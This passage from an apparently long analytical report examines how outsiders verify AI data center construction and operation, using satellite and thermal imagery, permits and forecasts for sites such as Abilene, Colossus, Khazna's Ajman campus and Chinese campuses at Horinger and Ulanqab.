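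In April, Bloomberg published a US-only version of Sightline's figures, with about 5 GW under construction out of 12 GW due in 2026. Other outlets soon turned this into a claim that half of the year's data centers had been delayed or cancelled. Knuhtsen and colleagues object that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. They think Sightline mainly tracks big, well-publicised projects, many of them from inexperienced developers, which are the most likely to be delayed. Their own forecast of what the big cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months.

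A third firm, SynMax, falls in between. Its *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* checks SemiAnalysis' forecast of 21 GW for the United States against satellite observations. Land had not been cleared for about 2 GW of that capacity, and several more gigawatts would have to be finished faster than such projects usually are.

Nearly any large site that opens in 2026 must have been under construction by March. If SynMax is right, the United States therefore had around three times Sightline's figure of 5 GW under construction by then. All three firms sell forecasts and have reason to find fault with their rivals. Still, such a large disagreement in a country with unusually open records suggests that estimates of another state's construction pipeline may be unreliable. The firms agree that a project with no visible work rarely opens on the date its developer gave.

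The share that is never built is harder to establish, because developers seldom announce that they have given up. Knuhtsen and colleagues give some likely examples. Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5 GW campus that would open its first 300 MW in 2026, but there has been no news since, and satellite images show no work. In June 2025, APR Energy announced a 400 MW campus in Texas with a first phase in early 2026, while it was still looking for a developer and customers. Estimates can also be too high because they count a site's full capacity too early. Cloudburst, another Texas developer, announced a 1.2 GW site and promised only 50 MW of it for 2026, but some public estimates counted the whole 1.2 GW for that year.

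### Khazna's data center at Ajman

Satellite images can show when a developer claims more progress than it has made. Khazna, the largest data center builder in the Middle East and North Africa, announced its site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates on 15 October 2024. It promised 20 halls of 5 MW each, operating by the third quarter of 2025. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's statements with dated satellite images.

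Satellite images confirm Khazna's first claim, that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image taken the day before Khazna's statement shows the outline of the site with a dark line inside it. A sharper image from a month later shows that the line was the beginning of a road.

On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, with large stretches of bare ground at the eastern end. Workers could hardly have finished the foundations and put up the steel in 18 days, and in late May and early June they were still covering the ground with what look like concrete slabs. The steel was nearing completion only around 22 August, four months after Khazna's announcement, and the eastern end was still open. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but it is hard to think of a meaning that fits the April image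 well.

The same statement exaggerated progress but gave a realistic completion date for the initial phase, December 2026, which is 15 months after the end of the original window. The original schedule was never very plausible. It allowed about 17 months even when counted from May 2024, when construction yards were visible, and the usual time is 18 to 30 months. The new date allows 26 months from the announcement, and later images are consistent with it, showing roof work well advanced by mid-November 2025.

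The Federation of American Scientists suggests reasons for such gaps, including changes of plan, ordinary delays, deliberate obfuscation and early announcements made for publicity. Inexperience is another reason. The cloud company Nebius expected to have 100 MW running by the end of 2025 at its New Jersey site, which was being built by a developer with no track record in the United States. In an image from 15 December, Knuhtsen and colleagues found enough working chillers for only about 25 MW.

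### Pauses and changes of plan

Large, well-financed companies also stop work. In January 2025, Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft pauses construction on portions of Mount Pleasant project* reported that Microsoft had halted early work on later phases of the campus now called Fairwater. The company said it was evaluating "scope and recent changes in technology", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft pauses construction on part of data center site in Mount Pleasant*. In March, Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft Halts Work On Future Phases of Wisconsin Data Centers* (2025) reported another pause, covering 900 acres. Work on the first phase continued throughout.

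By May 2026 workers had regraded the paused land for a new design of nine buildings. Epoch AI expects those nine to provide about 1,530 MW, two-thirds of the IT power at what is now the largest planned data center in its database. Removing the paused land from the forecast would therefore have been reasonable but wrong. In November 2025 Epoch forecast that the first phase would open in March 2026 and the whole campus by September 2027. The first building opened slightly late, on 16 April, but Epoch now expects the second in February 2027 and the other nine in May 2028.

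Announced capacity can also change tenants. OpenAI planned to expand its Abilene site from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW, then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site, so someone tracking OpenAI would record a cancellation even though no buildings in Abilene were cancelled.

Analysts' projections of a site's final size also change. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion to have about 5 million H100 equivalents when complete. In June 2026 it projected 3.7 million for January 2028, and by September Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* listed 4.1 million.

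### Rules for counting planned sites

Trackers limit these problems by ignoring most of what developers announce. Epoch AI includes a planned data center only if construction has started and its analysts think the project has a significant chance of completion, which in practice restricts its forecasts to the next two or three years. A site must also be on track to reach roughly 100 MW of IT power, though the threshold is lower outside the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

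Epoch also lists current and projected capacity separately, and the difference is large even among projects that pass its test. The five biggest planned sites should eventually have a combined 9.1 GW of IT power, but less than a third of that is operating. Two of the five, Hyperion and OpenAI's site in New Mexico, have not opened yet.

Other trackers use different criteria to judge whether a project is real. SynMax treats land clearing as the earliest visible sign, and had counted just under 35 GW of projects that had cleared land since April 2025. Knuhtsen and colleagues look for control of the site, equipment on order, a signed grid connection agreement or walls going up, and they push speculative projects back to 2028 or later.

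Counting projects from an early milestone, such as land clearing, gives more warning but includes more projects that stall. At Lordstown, Ohio, one of OpenAI's seven Stargate locations, some land had been cleared by April 2026, but there was no sign of a large data center, and the town had banned future ones. Epoch AI thinks the site will have no more than 0.3 GW of capacity.

Visible foundation work does not guarantee that a site will have power on time. At OpenAI's New Mexico site, foundation work was visible by April 2026, and Epoch projects 1,750 MW there in 2028. SemiAnalysis does not expect first power until 2029, because the site needs a new gas pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May the federal regulator opened a full review of the route. Images of the construction site would not show these obstacles, which are documented in regulatory filings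 about land many miles away.

### Scoring the forecasts for 2026

In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted the month in which each of five sites would reach 1 GW of total facility power. All five were well under way, so the forecast is a useful test of how much capacity is late or never built once speculative projects are excluded. Epoch's directory gives IT power, which the table converts to facility power by multiplying by Epoch's usual peak PUE (1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, 1.4 for xAI), or by 1.43 at Abilene, where Epoch has estimated both figures.

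| Site | Forecast month for 1 GW | Facility power that month | Shortfall | 1 GW reached, on current estimates | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | 750 MW | 250 MW | March 2026 | 2 months late |
| xAI Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 335 MW | 665 MW | June 2026 | 4 months late |
| Microsoft Fayetteville | March 2026 | 385 MW | 615 MW | Not reached, none projected | At least 9 months |
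| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 440 MW | 560 MW | July 2027 (projected) | 14 months late |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 590 MW | 410 MW | November 2026 | 4 months late |

The average site had half the power that Epoch had predicted for its forecast month. Even a short delay can cause a large shortfall because AI data centers grow in large steps, and a site can be hundreds of megawatts short if one or two buildings are a few months late. At three of the five sites, the delay was two to four months.

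The dates for those three depend little on the assumed PUE, but they do depend on Epoch's later estimates, so Epoch is partly checking its forecasts against its own estimates. For example, Epoch inferred the March date for New Carlisle from how long earlier buildings there had taken. Oracle's statement that it had delivered 618 MW at Abilene by 10 September provides some outside support for the date there. It implies about 880 MW of facility power, so the site had not reached 1 GW by then.

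The November date for Abilene is less certain. Epoch AI had moved the last two buildings from July to November after Oracle's post in April showed that the site was behind. It chose 1 November by assuming that Building 8 would open seven months after reaching a stage that Building 3 had reached in September 2025. But Epoch AI now expects Building 3 to open in late May, eight months after that stage, which suggests late November for Building 8. Oracle has not given a date.

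Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that all four buildings at Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, were operating by mid-June, three months after the forecast date. They have 636 MW of IT power, or 760 to 890 MW in total, depending on the peak PUE. If the forecast was for the same four buildings, Epoch overestimated their size as well as how soon they would be operating. It had called this site a borderline case, and at the time it was also overestimating the sister campus in Wisconsin. Two more buildings are under construction at Fayetteville, but Epoch does not know whether Microsoft will be the tenant.

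Part of Prometheus's 14-month delay in reaching 1 GW comes from the six buildings that Epoch dropped from its count in April 2026. Epoch had thought that five of them held 129,000 H100s. Those chips would need about 180 MW at the first Colossus's ratio of chips to power, and the sixth building would need perhaps 25 MW. Adding back that 205 MW would give the site 690 MW of facility power in May and put it past 1 GW around the end of November, six months late. Alternatively, assuming a higher peak PUE of 1.4 would bring the date on the current count forward to January 2027. The site would still be late under either change. Meta houses many of the chips in weatherproof tents, and several completed tents had to wait for the gas plants that would power them.

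Epoch has also revised figures for Prometheus that it had labelled as observed. In June, its chart showed about 760,000 H100e there from 28 May. The directory now gives 419,000 for that date and doesn't reach about 760,000 until 30 November.

The forecasts were more accurate for total capacity than for individual sites. If all five sites had been on time, they would have had a combined capacity of at least 5 GW by the end of July. They had about 4.2 GW, and passed 5 GW around the start of November. By then, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had each grown well past a gigawatt, which made up for the sites that fell short. Forecasts like these would therefore be more reliable for a state estimating a rival's total capacity than for one worried about a particular site.

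Epoch also did better than Elon Musk. According to 3DTested, Musk claimed in January that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW and would grow to 1.5 GW in April. If both figures meant total facility power, Epoch's estimates have the site reaching 1 GW in June and 1.5 GW between then and the end of November.

### Unbuilt projects and suspected concealment

A state that added up a rival's announcements would greatly overestimate how much computing capacity the rival would soon have. Sightline found 11 GW of announced capacity with no construction under way. At the density of the largest current sites, that would hold roughly 9 to 12 million H100e, depending on whether the figure refers to facility or IT power. This is at least half the computing that Epoch has yet to locate worldwide. Announced Chinese projects raise the same problem, and there are fewer permits to check them against. A government that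 believed such totals might build faster to keep up, or abandon a limit it thought its rival was about to break.

A state looking for undeclared clusters might also check announced data centers that seem not to have been built. If the site's location is known, a cheap satellite image will usually show whether anyone has built there, but not whether the owner has built somewhere else. OpenAI moved capacity planned for Abilene to other sites for commercial reasons, and a government moving a cluster to a secret site would leave much the same evidence of a public plan and an unbuilt site. Since over a quarter of projects run late, a government could announce a cancellation and continue the project elsewhere without attracting much notice.

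Equipment orders can help show whether a cancelled project was merely speculative. A speculative project typically has no turbines, transformers or chips on order, so cancelling it leaves little equipment to account for. If a rival cancelled a data center but still took delivery of its equipment, other states would have good reason to ask where the equipment went. The joint US-Soviet commission set up in 1972 was meant to handle questions of that sort. Microsoft explained its Wisconsin pause at once, but the new grading that confirmed the explanation appeared in Epoch's timeline only 16 months later, about four times as long as xAI took to build the first Colossus.

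## Can outsiders tell whether a data center is running?

A finished data center can stand idle, and a working one rarely uses all the power it could. Epoch AI estimates that data centers use 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average, because chips sit idle some of the time and equipment needs maintenance. When Epoch's database covered 96 sites, their combined capacity was 19.6 GW, so they probably used about 12 to 16 GW on average. Outsiders can often tell that a known site is running from its heat, fans or turbine exhaust. They are much worse at telling how hard it is running, and they cannot see what its chips are computing.

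An agreement might restrict how states use their data centers as well as how many they build. If it required a state to switch off a 1 GW data center, a rival would only have to notice that the site was still giving off hundreds of megawatts of heat. A rule that let the site run at 60% of capacity but not at 80% would be far harder to check. The difference is 200 MW, roughly what the servers in the first cluster at Colossus 2 need. That is within the normal range of variation.

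### What a thermal camera measures

All surfaces give off infrared radiation, and warmer ones give off more. A thermal camera records this radiation, and software converts it into a brightness temperature, the temperature at which an ideal emitter would give off the same amount. Chillers, transformers and turbines warm up when they run, so they usually look warmer than idle ones in thermal images.

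Temperature alone is not enough to estimate power, however. A chiller removing 1 MW of heat warms the air passing through it by about 10 °C if its fans move 80 cubic metres a second, but by only 5 °C if they move twice as much. Estimating power from the temperature of cooling towers is even harder, because they work by evaporation and may be little warmer than their surroundings.

Resolution limits what thermal satellite images can show. Landsat 8's free thermal images have pixels 100 metres across. Friedland (2025) used them to show that a QTS data center in Atlanta was visibly warmer than the surrounding area. But the hypothetical 10 MW building that Koopmanschap and Barten described would fill only a fifth of one pixel. SatVu, a London company, sells thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels. These can distinguish rows of cooling units, though a one-metre chiller fan is less than a third of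 a pixel wide.

Each of these sharper images covers little ground. UP42's *SatVu*, a reseller's product page, lists a scene size of 4.5 by 3.5 km, so it would take about 120 scenes to cover Madison County and about half a million to cover the contiguous United States. The page also lists daily revisits, but the satellite may have to look up to 45° to the side to make them. At 45°, from its altitude of 500 km, each pixel would stretch to cover roughly 5 by 8 metres of ground.

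Thick cloud blocks the infrared wavelengths that SatVu's camera detects, so SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) is wrong to tell investors that the company's monitoring works "regardless of weather". Standard customers of UP42 cannot set the maximum cloud cover below 25%, and customers who pay for high priority cannot set a maximum at all. Sunlight also makes daytime images harder to interpret. The camera uses a narrower band of wavelengths by day than at night, presumably to avoid reflected sunlight, and dark roofs and car parks get hot on a sunny afternoon whether or not the data center is running.

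Many other industrial sites are hot, and steel mills, refineries and power stations are often much hotter than a data center. An analyst therefore learns most by comparing a building with an identical neighbour, or with itself before it opened. Thermal imaging is thus useful for monitoring a known data center, but much less useful for finding a new one.

### SatVu's image of Rockdale

The most widely publicised thermal satellite image of a data center shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) released the image in December 2025 and says the distinct heat from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the site were active and which were dormant.

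The image seems to show active equipment at a known site. The machines at Rockdale were mining bitcoin, and AI chips using the same power would give off the same heat, so heat alone doesn't reveal whether a site is doing AI work. SatVu has a commercial interest in the result because it sells these images to investors who want to know when a data center starts operating. It published no power readings with the image, so nobody can check how closely the heat tracked the mine's actual power use.

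SatVu described the image as "near-real-time", but it was about two years old. It came from the company's first satellite, HotSat-1, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. HotSat-1 stopped working in December 2023, six months after launch, according to eoPortal.

SatVu's HotSat-2 satellite launched on 30 March 2026. Its first published images were of energy sites, including a Cuban refinery imaged two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude, according to ADS's *SatVu releases first light imagery from HotSat-2* (2026). In August, another firm, AllSource Analysis, used the satellite's data along with other sources to conclude that a gas liquefaction unit in Texas was running. This is the closest thing so far to an outside test, but it wasn't done on a data center, and AllSource was working with SatVu, which published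 the result in *Hot or Not* (2026). UP42 displays a HotSat-2 image of a data center in Abilene without any analysis. Nobody appears to have published an independent test on a data center.

Abilene would be a good test site because its eight buildings share a design and have opened at different times, so an analyst could compare running buildings with idle ones on the same day. The test would also show which buildings are running, which has been hard to determine from ordinary images. In March 2026 Epoch AI could see that the last four buildings had roofs but could not confirm that they were operating, and it later miscounted the running buildings twice.

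### Fans, cars and drones

Ordinary satellite images can sometimes show that cooling fans are turning. The camera records each color at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each color and leaves colored smears. Epoch AI judged two buildings at Meta's Eagle Mountain site to be operating because it saw these smears on many of the fans and cars parked at the entrances. It has used the same sign at Huawei's Horinger campus. The Federation of American Scientists gives less weight to vehicles, which it says show only that staff are probably on site.

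Blurred fans are good evidence that the cooling system was on at that moment. Still fans are weaker evidence that a data center is off, because some units may be idle on a cool day. Operation is easier to rule out when a building is unfinished. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* judged in June 2026 that nothing at the site was running, because no building had a complete roof.

Drones can get much closer. SynMax flew one with a thermal camera over Abilene and reported in *Vulcan Weekly Research* that all the heat exchangers it surveyed on the first two buildings were warm. This shows that something inside was using a lot of electricity, but engineers testing new servers would warm the heat exchangers too, so SynMax goes too far in calling it "definitive evidence of live AI workloads". The company published the survey after the developer, Crusoe, had announced that the site was live, so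 the survey confirmed an opening that was already public.

### The turbines in Memphis

The clearest case of outsiders using heat to catch a company out comes from xAI's first Colossus data center. According to *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline from the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit legal group, xAI began installing gas turbines there shortly after the project was announced in June 2024, and local residents were the first to notice them. In August, SELC asked the Shelby County Health Department for the site's permits, learned that there were none, and urged the department to investigate.

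The county said temporary turbines did not need permits, according to The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines long term. The Federation of American Scientists says xAI was offered permits for 15 turbines in 2024, but SELC's records request and the date of the application make that unlikely.

SELC then commissioned a flight over the site. On 9 April 2025 it released photographs, taken on 31 March, that showed 35 turbines. Days later the mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, who had been in contact with xAI, said, "There are 35, but there are only 15 that are on." He said the others were in storage there, according to e-mc2.gr's *Elon Musk’s xAI accused of pollution over Memphis supercomputer*, a repost of a *Guardian* article.

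An ordinary photograph could not show how many turbines were running, so SELC sent up a photographer with a handheld thermal camera. The new pictures showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off significant heat. SELC published them on 24 April, the day before a public hearing on the permit. A few of the warm turbines might have been cooling down or on standby, but that could hardly explain why there were 18 more than the 15 the mayor had said were on.

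The test worked partly because the mayor had given a number that could be checked with a single flight. It also needed an aircraft overhead, and a state could not fly one over a rival's territory without permission. A satellite could have counted the turbines, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, but SatVu had no satellite working at the time that could show which ones were hot.

Other evidence from the air was less specific. The campaign group Oil Field Witness filmed the turbines' emissions with a gas-imaging camera, and a retired Texas regulator corroborated its main conclusions, according to Gas Outlook. SELC also cites a study based on NASA data that found 3% more nitrogen dioxide in the area after xAI arrived. A rise that small, near a steel mill and a power station, could not have shown how many turbines were running.

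xAI's defence was that it did not need a permit. In a webinar quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, a speaker making the company's case said that rules allowed temporary sources to stay for up to 364 days without one. The county broadly agreed. On 2 July it approved 15 turbines and, by SELC's account, adopted a policy of letting companies run temporary ones without permits. By then SELC had threatened to sue on behalf of the civil rights organisation NAACP, and xAI had removed the extra turbines. SELC appealed against the county's decisions, but a local board dismissed the appeal as moot in December.

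Outsiders established the facts, but slowly. The data center had been running for about eight months when the thermal images came out, and xAI kept the extra turbines for about two months after that. A state worried about a training run might have learned of it too late.

### The same dispute at Colossus 2

In July 2025 an xAI affiliate bought a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Colossus 2. Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that turbines there would be exempt from permits because they sat on trailers and would stay less than a year. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center, the first public sign that the turbines were running came in November, when neighbours complained about the noise.

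In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that even portable or temporary turbines need permits. Later that month the news organisation Floodlight filmed the plant with a thermal drone, as it describes in *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules*. At least 15 of the 27 turbines were running, according to DroneXL (2026).

The footage also allows a rough check on the power of Colossus 2. The 27 turbines could generate 495 MW, or about 18 MW each, so 15 average turbines could produce up to 275 MW. Epoch's estimates imply that the data center had about 335 MW of facility power in February, and 60 to 80% of that is 200 to 270 MW. The figures are consistent, but only roughly, because more than 15 turbines may have been running and a hot turbine may not be working at full power.

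The expansion continued after the exposure. In March Mississippi approved 41 turbines at the site. The NAACP sued in April over the unpermitted ones, and in May asked the court to shut them down while the case continued. By June there were 57 turbines, according to court filings cited in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported that the Justice Department and Mississippi's governor backed xAI.

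On 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI. She found that the plant was not a "mobile source" and that the state regulator's view did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She did not decide whether xAI broke the law, and the request for a shutdown appears still to be pending.

### What the chips are doing

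Outsiders can tell from heat and exhaust that a data center is using electricity, but not who is using its chips. Anthropic now rents the first Colossus, for example, and the cooling units would look much the same whether Anthropic or xAI were using the chips.

Satellite images do not show whether a data center's chips are training a model or answering users' questions. A continuous record of power use might give some clues, because demand from users tends to rise and fall over the day while a training run can continue through the night. A satellite that passes once a day cannot provide such a record, and an owner could mix the two kinds of work to blur the pattern. A state trying to catch a forbidden training run inside a permitted data center would therefore need evidence from inside, such as documents, informants or monitoring equipment on the chips.

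The Defense Department revealed an important use of Colossus 2's chips in court in June 2026. It called the data center critical to national security and said the military had used xAI's model, Grok, to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war, according to *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026). Floodlight had filmed the data center's turbines running five months earlier, but the footage could not have shown what Grok was being used for.

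## What can be seen of AI data centers in China?

Outside analysts can find and measure large AI data centers in China, but they have published good estimates for very few. Epoch AI's figures for three major Chinese sites total about 257,000 H100e, probably around 8% of the country's AI computing. China is the hardest test so far because its companies publish fewer permits and filings than American ones. It is also the rival that most AI agreements would have to cover. Still, most of the large Chinese projects that outsiders know about were never secret, and local governments often advertise them.

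### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Epoch AI searched China's main data center hubs for AI sites, then examined several of the largest candidates in depth (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). One was a campus in the Horinger New Area near Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips.

Horinger was an obvious place to look. Land clearing for Huawei's buildings began on 8 October 2023, after an official ceremony. Less than two months later, the state-run newspaper Global Times publicised the wider cluster, with room for about 950,000 servers, in *A glimpse of Horinger data center cluster in N China* (2023). The commercial directory Baxtel even gives a street name in its *Huawei* entry. The detection lag was therefore probably close to zero, although Epoch published its detailed study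 17 months after the first building opened, by its own estimate.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In the two zones with enough cooling for AI work, Epoch found four buildings that looked complete and used its cooling model to estimate that they could support 286 MW of IT power.

The images also helped show which buildings were running. In March 2026 there seemed to be water vapor above the cooling towers of Building 1, but none above Building 4, where a crane was still standing. By August, moving fans indicated that three of the four buildings were operating. For the last building, Epoch relied on a local government notice that it had passed a completion step around 23 September, and allowed three more months for the servers to be installed.

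The published figures imply the following steps from 286 MW to 81,000 H100e.

| Step | Result | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the cooling of four buildings | 286 MW | Images and Epoch's cooling model |
| Allow for empty racks | about 217 MW | A report that 76% of racks in the Horinger New Area are occupied |
| Leave out the building not yet running | 170 MW | Images and the local government notice |
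| Work out the chips | 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs | Estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months from sale to use |
| Convert to computing capacity | 81,000 H100e | Huawei's disclosures, which put a 910C at about 0.76 H100e |

Images support the first step and much of the third. The occupancy rate is weaker evidence because it covers a district with many operators, and Huawei may fill a larger or smaller share of its own racks. If the three running buildings were full, they would have about 224 MW and 107,000 H100e. But the cooling may be oversized. The cooling at Google's Omaha site could support 2.4 times the IT power that Epoch lists, and the same excess at Horinger would reduce the estimate to about 33,000 H100e.

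No outside observer has seen the chips at Horinger. Huawei's documents indicate that the campus has "hypernode" servers, which Huawei designed mainly for training and running large models, so some AI use is very likely. Huawei can also reasonably be expected to use its own accelerators, but Epoch had assumed the same at Wuhu before it cut its estimate there by 45%. A similar cut at Horinger would leave about 45,000 H100e.

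Epoch's 90% interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, which seems sensible given these doubts. Cottier and Bye put the central estimate at about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million H100e, which makes Horinger about 5.5% as large. Epoch's conclusion that Horinger is far smaller holds even if it is wrong about the chips. If all four buildings used their full 286 MW to run Nvidia B200s, they would have only about 390,000 H100e, just over a quarter of Colossus 2's capacity. The estimate is much less useful for checking a limit of, say, 100,000 H100e, because the interval extends well above and below that limit.

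### Fewer records and less visible equipment

Public records are scarce in China, so analysts have fewer ways to check a site's power and often do not know who owns the chips. Substations there are often inside buildings, so an analyst may be unable to compare a site's cooling equipment with its grid connection. Epoch lists no substation, utility figures or generator permit among its evidence for Horinger, so its estimate of the site's power depends heavily on a single method.

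Ownership is especially hard to establish at the campus described in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, also in Inner Mongolia. VNET, a company that builds and leases data centers, announced its agreement with the city government around the time land clearing began in March 2024, so the project was public from the start. Epoch estimates that four buildings there now have 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100e. However, it calls its view that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, owns the chips "speculative", and it infers the chip type from which chips were available.

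If all the chips at VNET's site are 910Cs, it has about 162,000 of them. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would ship 653,000 910Cs in 2025, and Epoch's timeline has all four buildings operating by December that year. The campus would therefore have taken about a quarter of the year's supply. A customer as large as ByteDance could have bought that many, but nobody has confirmed the tenant, so such a large share is a reason for caution.

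Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, explain why such gaps are common. ByteDance uses about a fifth of the data center capacity in China and rents nearly all of it, but it is private and files no American annual report. VNET is one of only two Chinese data center landlords listed in the United States, and several of the largest landlords have never listed anywhere. Most of the original documents are in Chinese. Published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

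SemiAnalysis sells a model that covers more than 1,000 Chinese data centers with a combined capacity of over 24 GW. It includes data centers of every kind, so the total is a poor measure of AI capacity. But its coverage suggests that finding the buildings is easier than working out which ones contain accelerators, and of what type.

Construction speed may also be a problem. According to Everlyn and colleagues, Chinese builders routinely deliver a 100 MW facility in under 12 months. The two Inner Mongolian sites that Epoch covers were slower. Horinger's first building took 20 months from land clearing to operation, and VNET's took 15.

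Readers often cannot check older estimates. Epoch's GPU clusters dataset, the basis of *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), includes anonymised Chinese entries. These entries give no name or address, so readers cannot match one to a building, look for the building's cooling equipment, or tell whether a newer dataset includes the same cluster.

### Plans for banned chips in the western deserts

A close reader can still learn a good deal about AI data centers from Chinese records. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about three dozen data centers in the country's western deserts. Its reporters had analysed investment approvals, tender documents and company filings, according to the extracts in skybrian-links' *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips*. The US government had granted no licences to sell these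 chips to China.

About 80,500 of the 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips planned for Chinese data centers were meant for one compound at Yiwu, in Xinjiang, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. With that many chips, Yiwu would have almost exactly the computing capacity that Epoch now estimates for Horinger. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* dates the project approvals to the last quarter of 2024 and says Bloomberg confirmed a construction site outside the town. Its headline is wrong to say "secures", because the companies had plans for the chips but had not been shown to have them.

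The documents showed who wanted to build, where, and with which chips, and the visit showed that construction was under way. Neither showed how the companies would get the chips or whether any had arrived. Bloomberg said it had found no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 banned chips or could do so. It also found no evidence that the smaller numbers US officials believed were in China had gone to centralised sites. Eight operators in Yiwu ignored or refused interview requests, or agreed and then cancelled.

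People familiar with American investigations of chip smuggling told Bloomberg they had not known about the construction in Xinjiang. They also knew of no smuggling network that could supply more than 100,000 chips to one place. Nvidia doubted that a large data center could run efficiently on smuggled products, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. The investigators' doubts are stronger evidence, since Nvidia had an interest in playing down smuggling. The case also shows that reporters using open records can learn of a project before some enforcement officials do, though intelligence agencies may have known more.

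An analyst could use satellite images to check whether the Yiwu compound has enough cooling for 80,500 H100s, which would need about 112 MW of IT power at the first Colossus's ratio of chips to power. Enough cooling would not prove that the H100s were there, because the halls could still contain Huawei chips, or very few chips of any kind.

### Z.AI and DeepSeek

The evidence for some of China's largest reported AI projects is much thinner than the evidence for Horinger. In July 2026, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), which develops the GLM models, was reported to have finished a 1 GW data center that uses only Chinese chips. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that part of it was already operating. *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026) attributes the claim to people familiar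 with the matter. Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions, and none of these reports gives a location.

A finished building of that size may contain few chips. *Z.AI建成1吉瓦数据中心仅用国产芯片 股价涨37%* (2026), from the financial portal 中财网, puts the number installed at 10,000 or more. At Horinger's ratio of about 1.5 kW per chip, 10,000 chips would need only 15 MW. Using a full gigawatt would take around 670,000 chips, nearly three-quarters of the 907,000 Ascend 910Cs that Epoch estimates Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. Z.AI may be using other Chinese chips too, but it is very unlikely to have had a full gigawatt of chips in July.

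Ten days later, Bloomberg seemed to describe the project as unfinished. *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), an account of Bloomberg's reporting on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, says that Z.AI was still building its 1 GW project and that a data center of that size would be far larger than any that a Chinese company then operated. The shell may have been complete while most of the equipment was missing, which would reconcile the two reports.

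The same article describes a plan by DeepSeek, another leading Chinese model developer, to add 1 GW in Ulanqab, about 350 km northwest of Beijing. DeepSeek would build part of the capacity and rent the rest, and some of it would be running by late 2027 or early 2028. In September, TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek intended to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

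The chip order would provide much less computing than "gigawatt" suggests. Epoch's projection for the next building at Horinger implies that each 950DT is worth about half an H100 and needs 1.8 kW of IT power. At that rate, 160,000 chips would provide about 80,000 H100e, roughly what Horinger has today, and use less than 300 MW. TechNode's sources said the order would fill only part of the site.

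DeepSeek's interest in Ulanqab was visible months before the July report. In April it advertised for data center managers and engineers there, according to *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The city government's website mentioned the advertisement in May, and the city's data bureau listed DeepSeek among companies planning to train large models locally. But TechNode's sources said DeepSeek would use the 160,000 chips to answer users' questions and had no current plan to train models on them. The two accounts may refer to different facilities.

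Nobody appears to have published satellite images confirming either company's gigawatt project. An analyst would first need a location for Z.AI's project. DeepSeek's is known to be in Ulanqab, but the city is full of similar construction. On 12 October, one development zone there had 22 computing projects under construction and nearly 30,000 workers, according to 凤凰网's *北方小城化身中国最热AI工地！近3万建设工人 Deepseek梁文锋在此砸下400亿* (2026). In August, developers had announced five more data centers in another district, with a combined planned capacity of 6.3 GW. An analyst could easily attribute a large building in the city to the wrong company.

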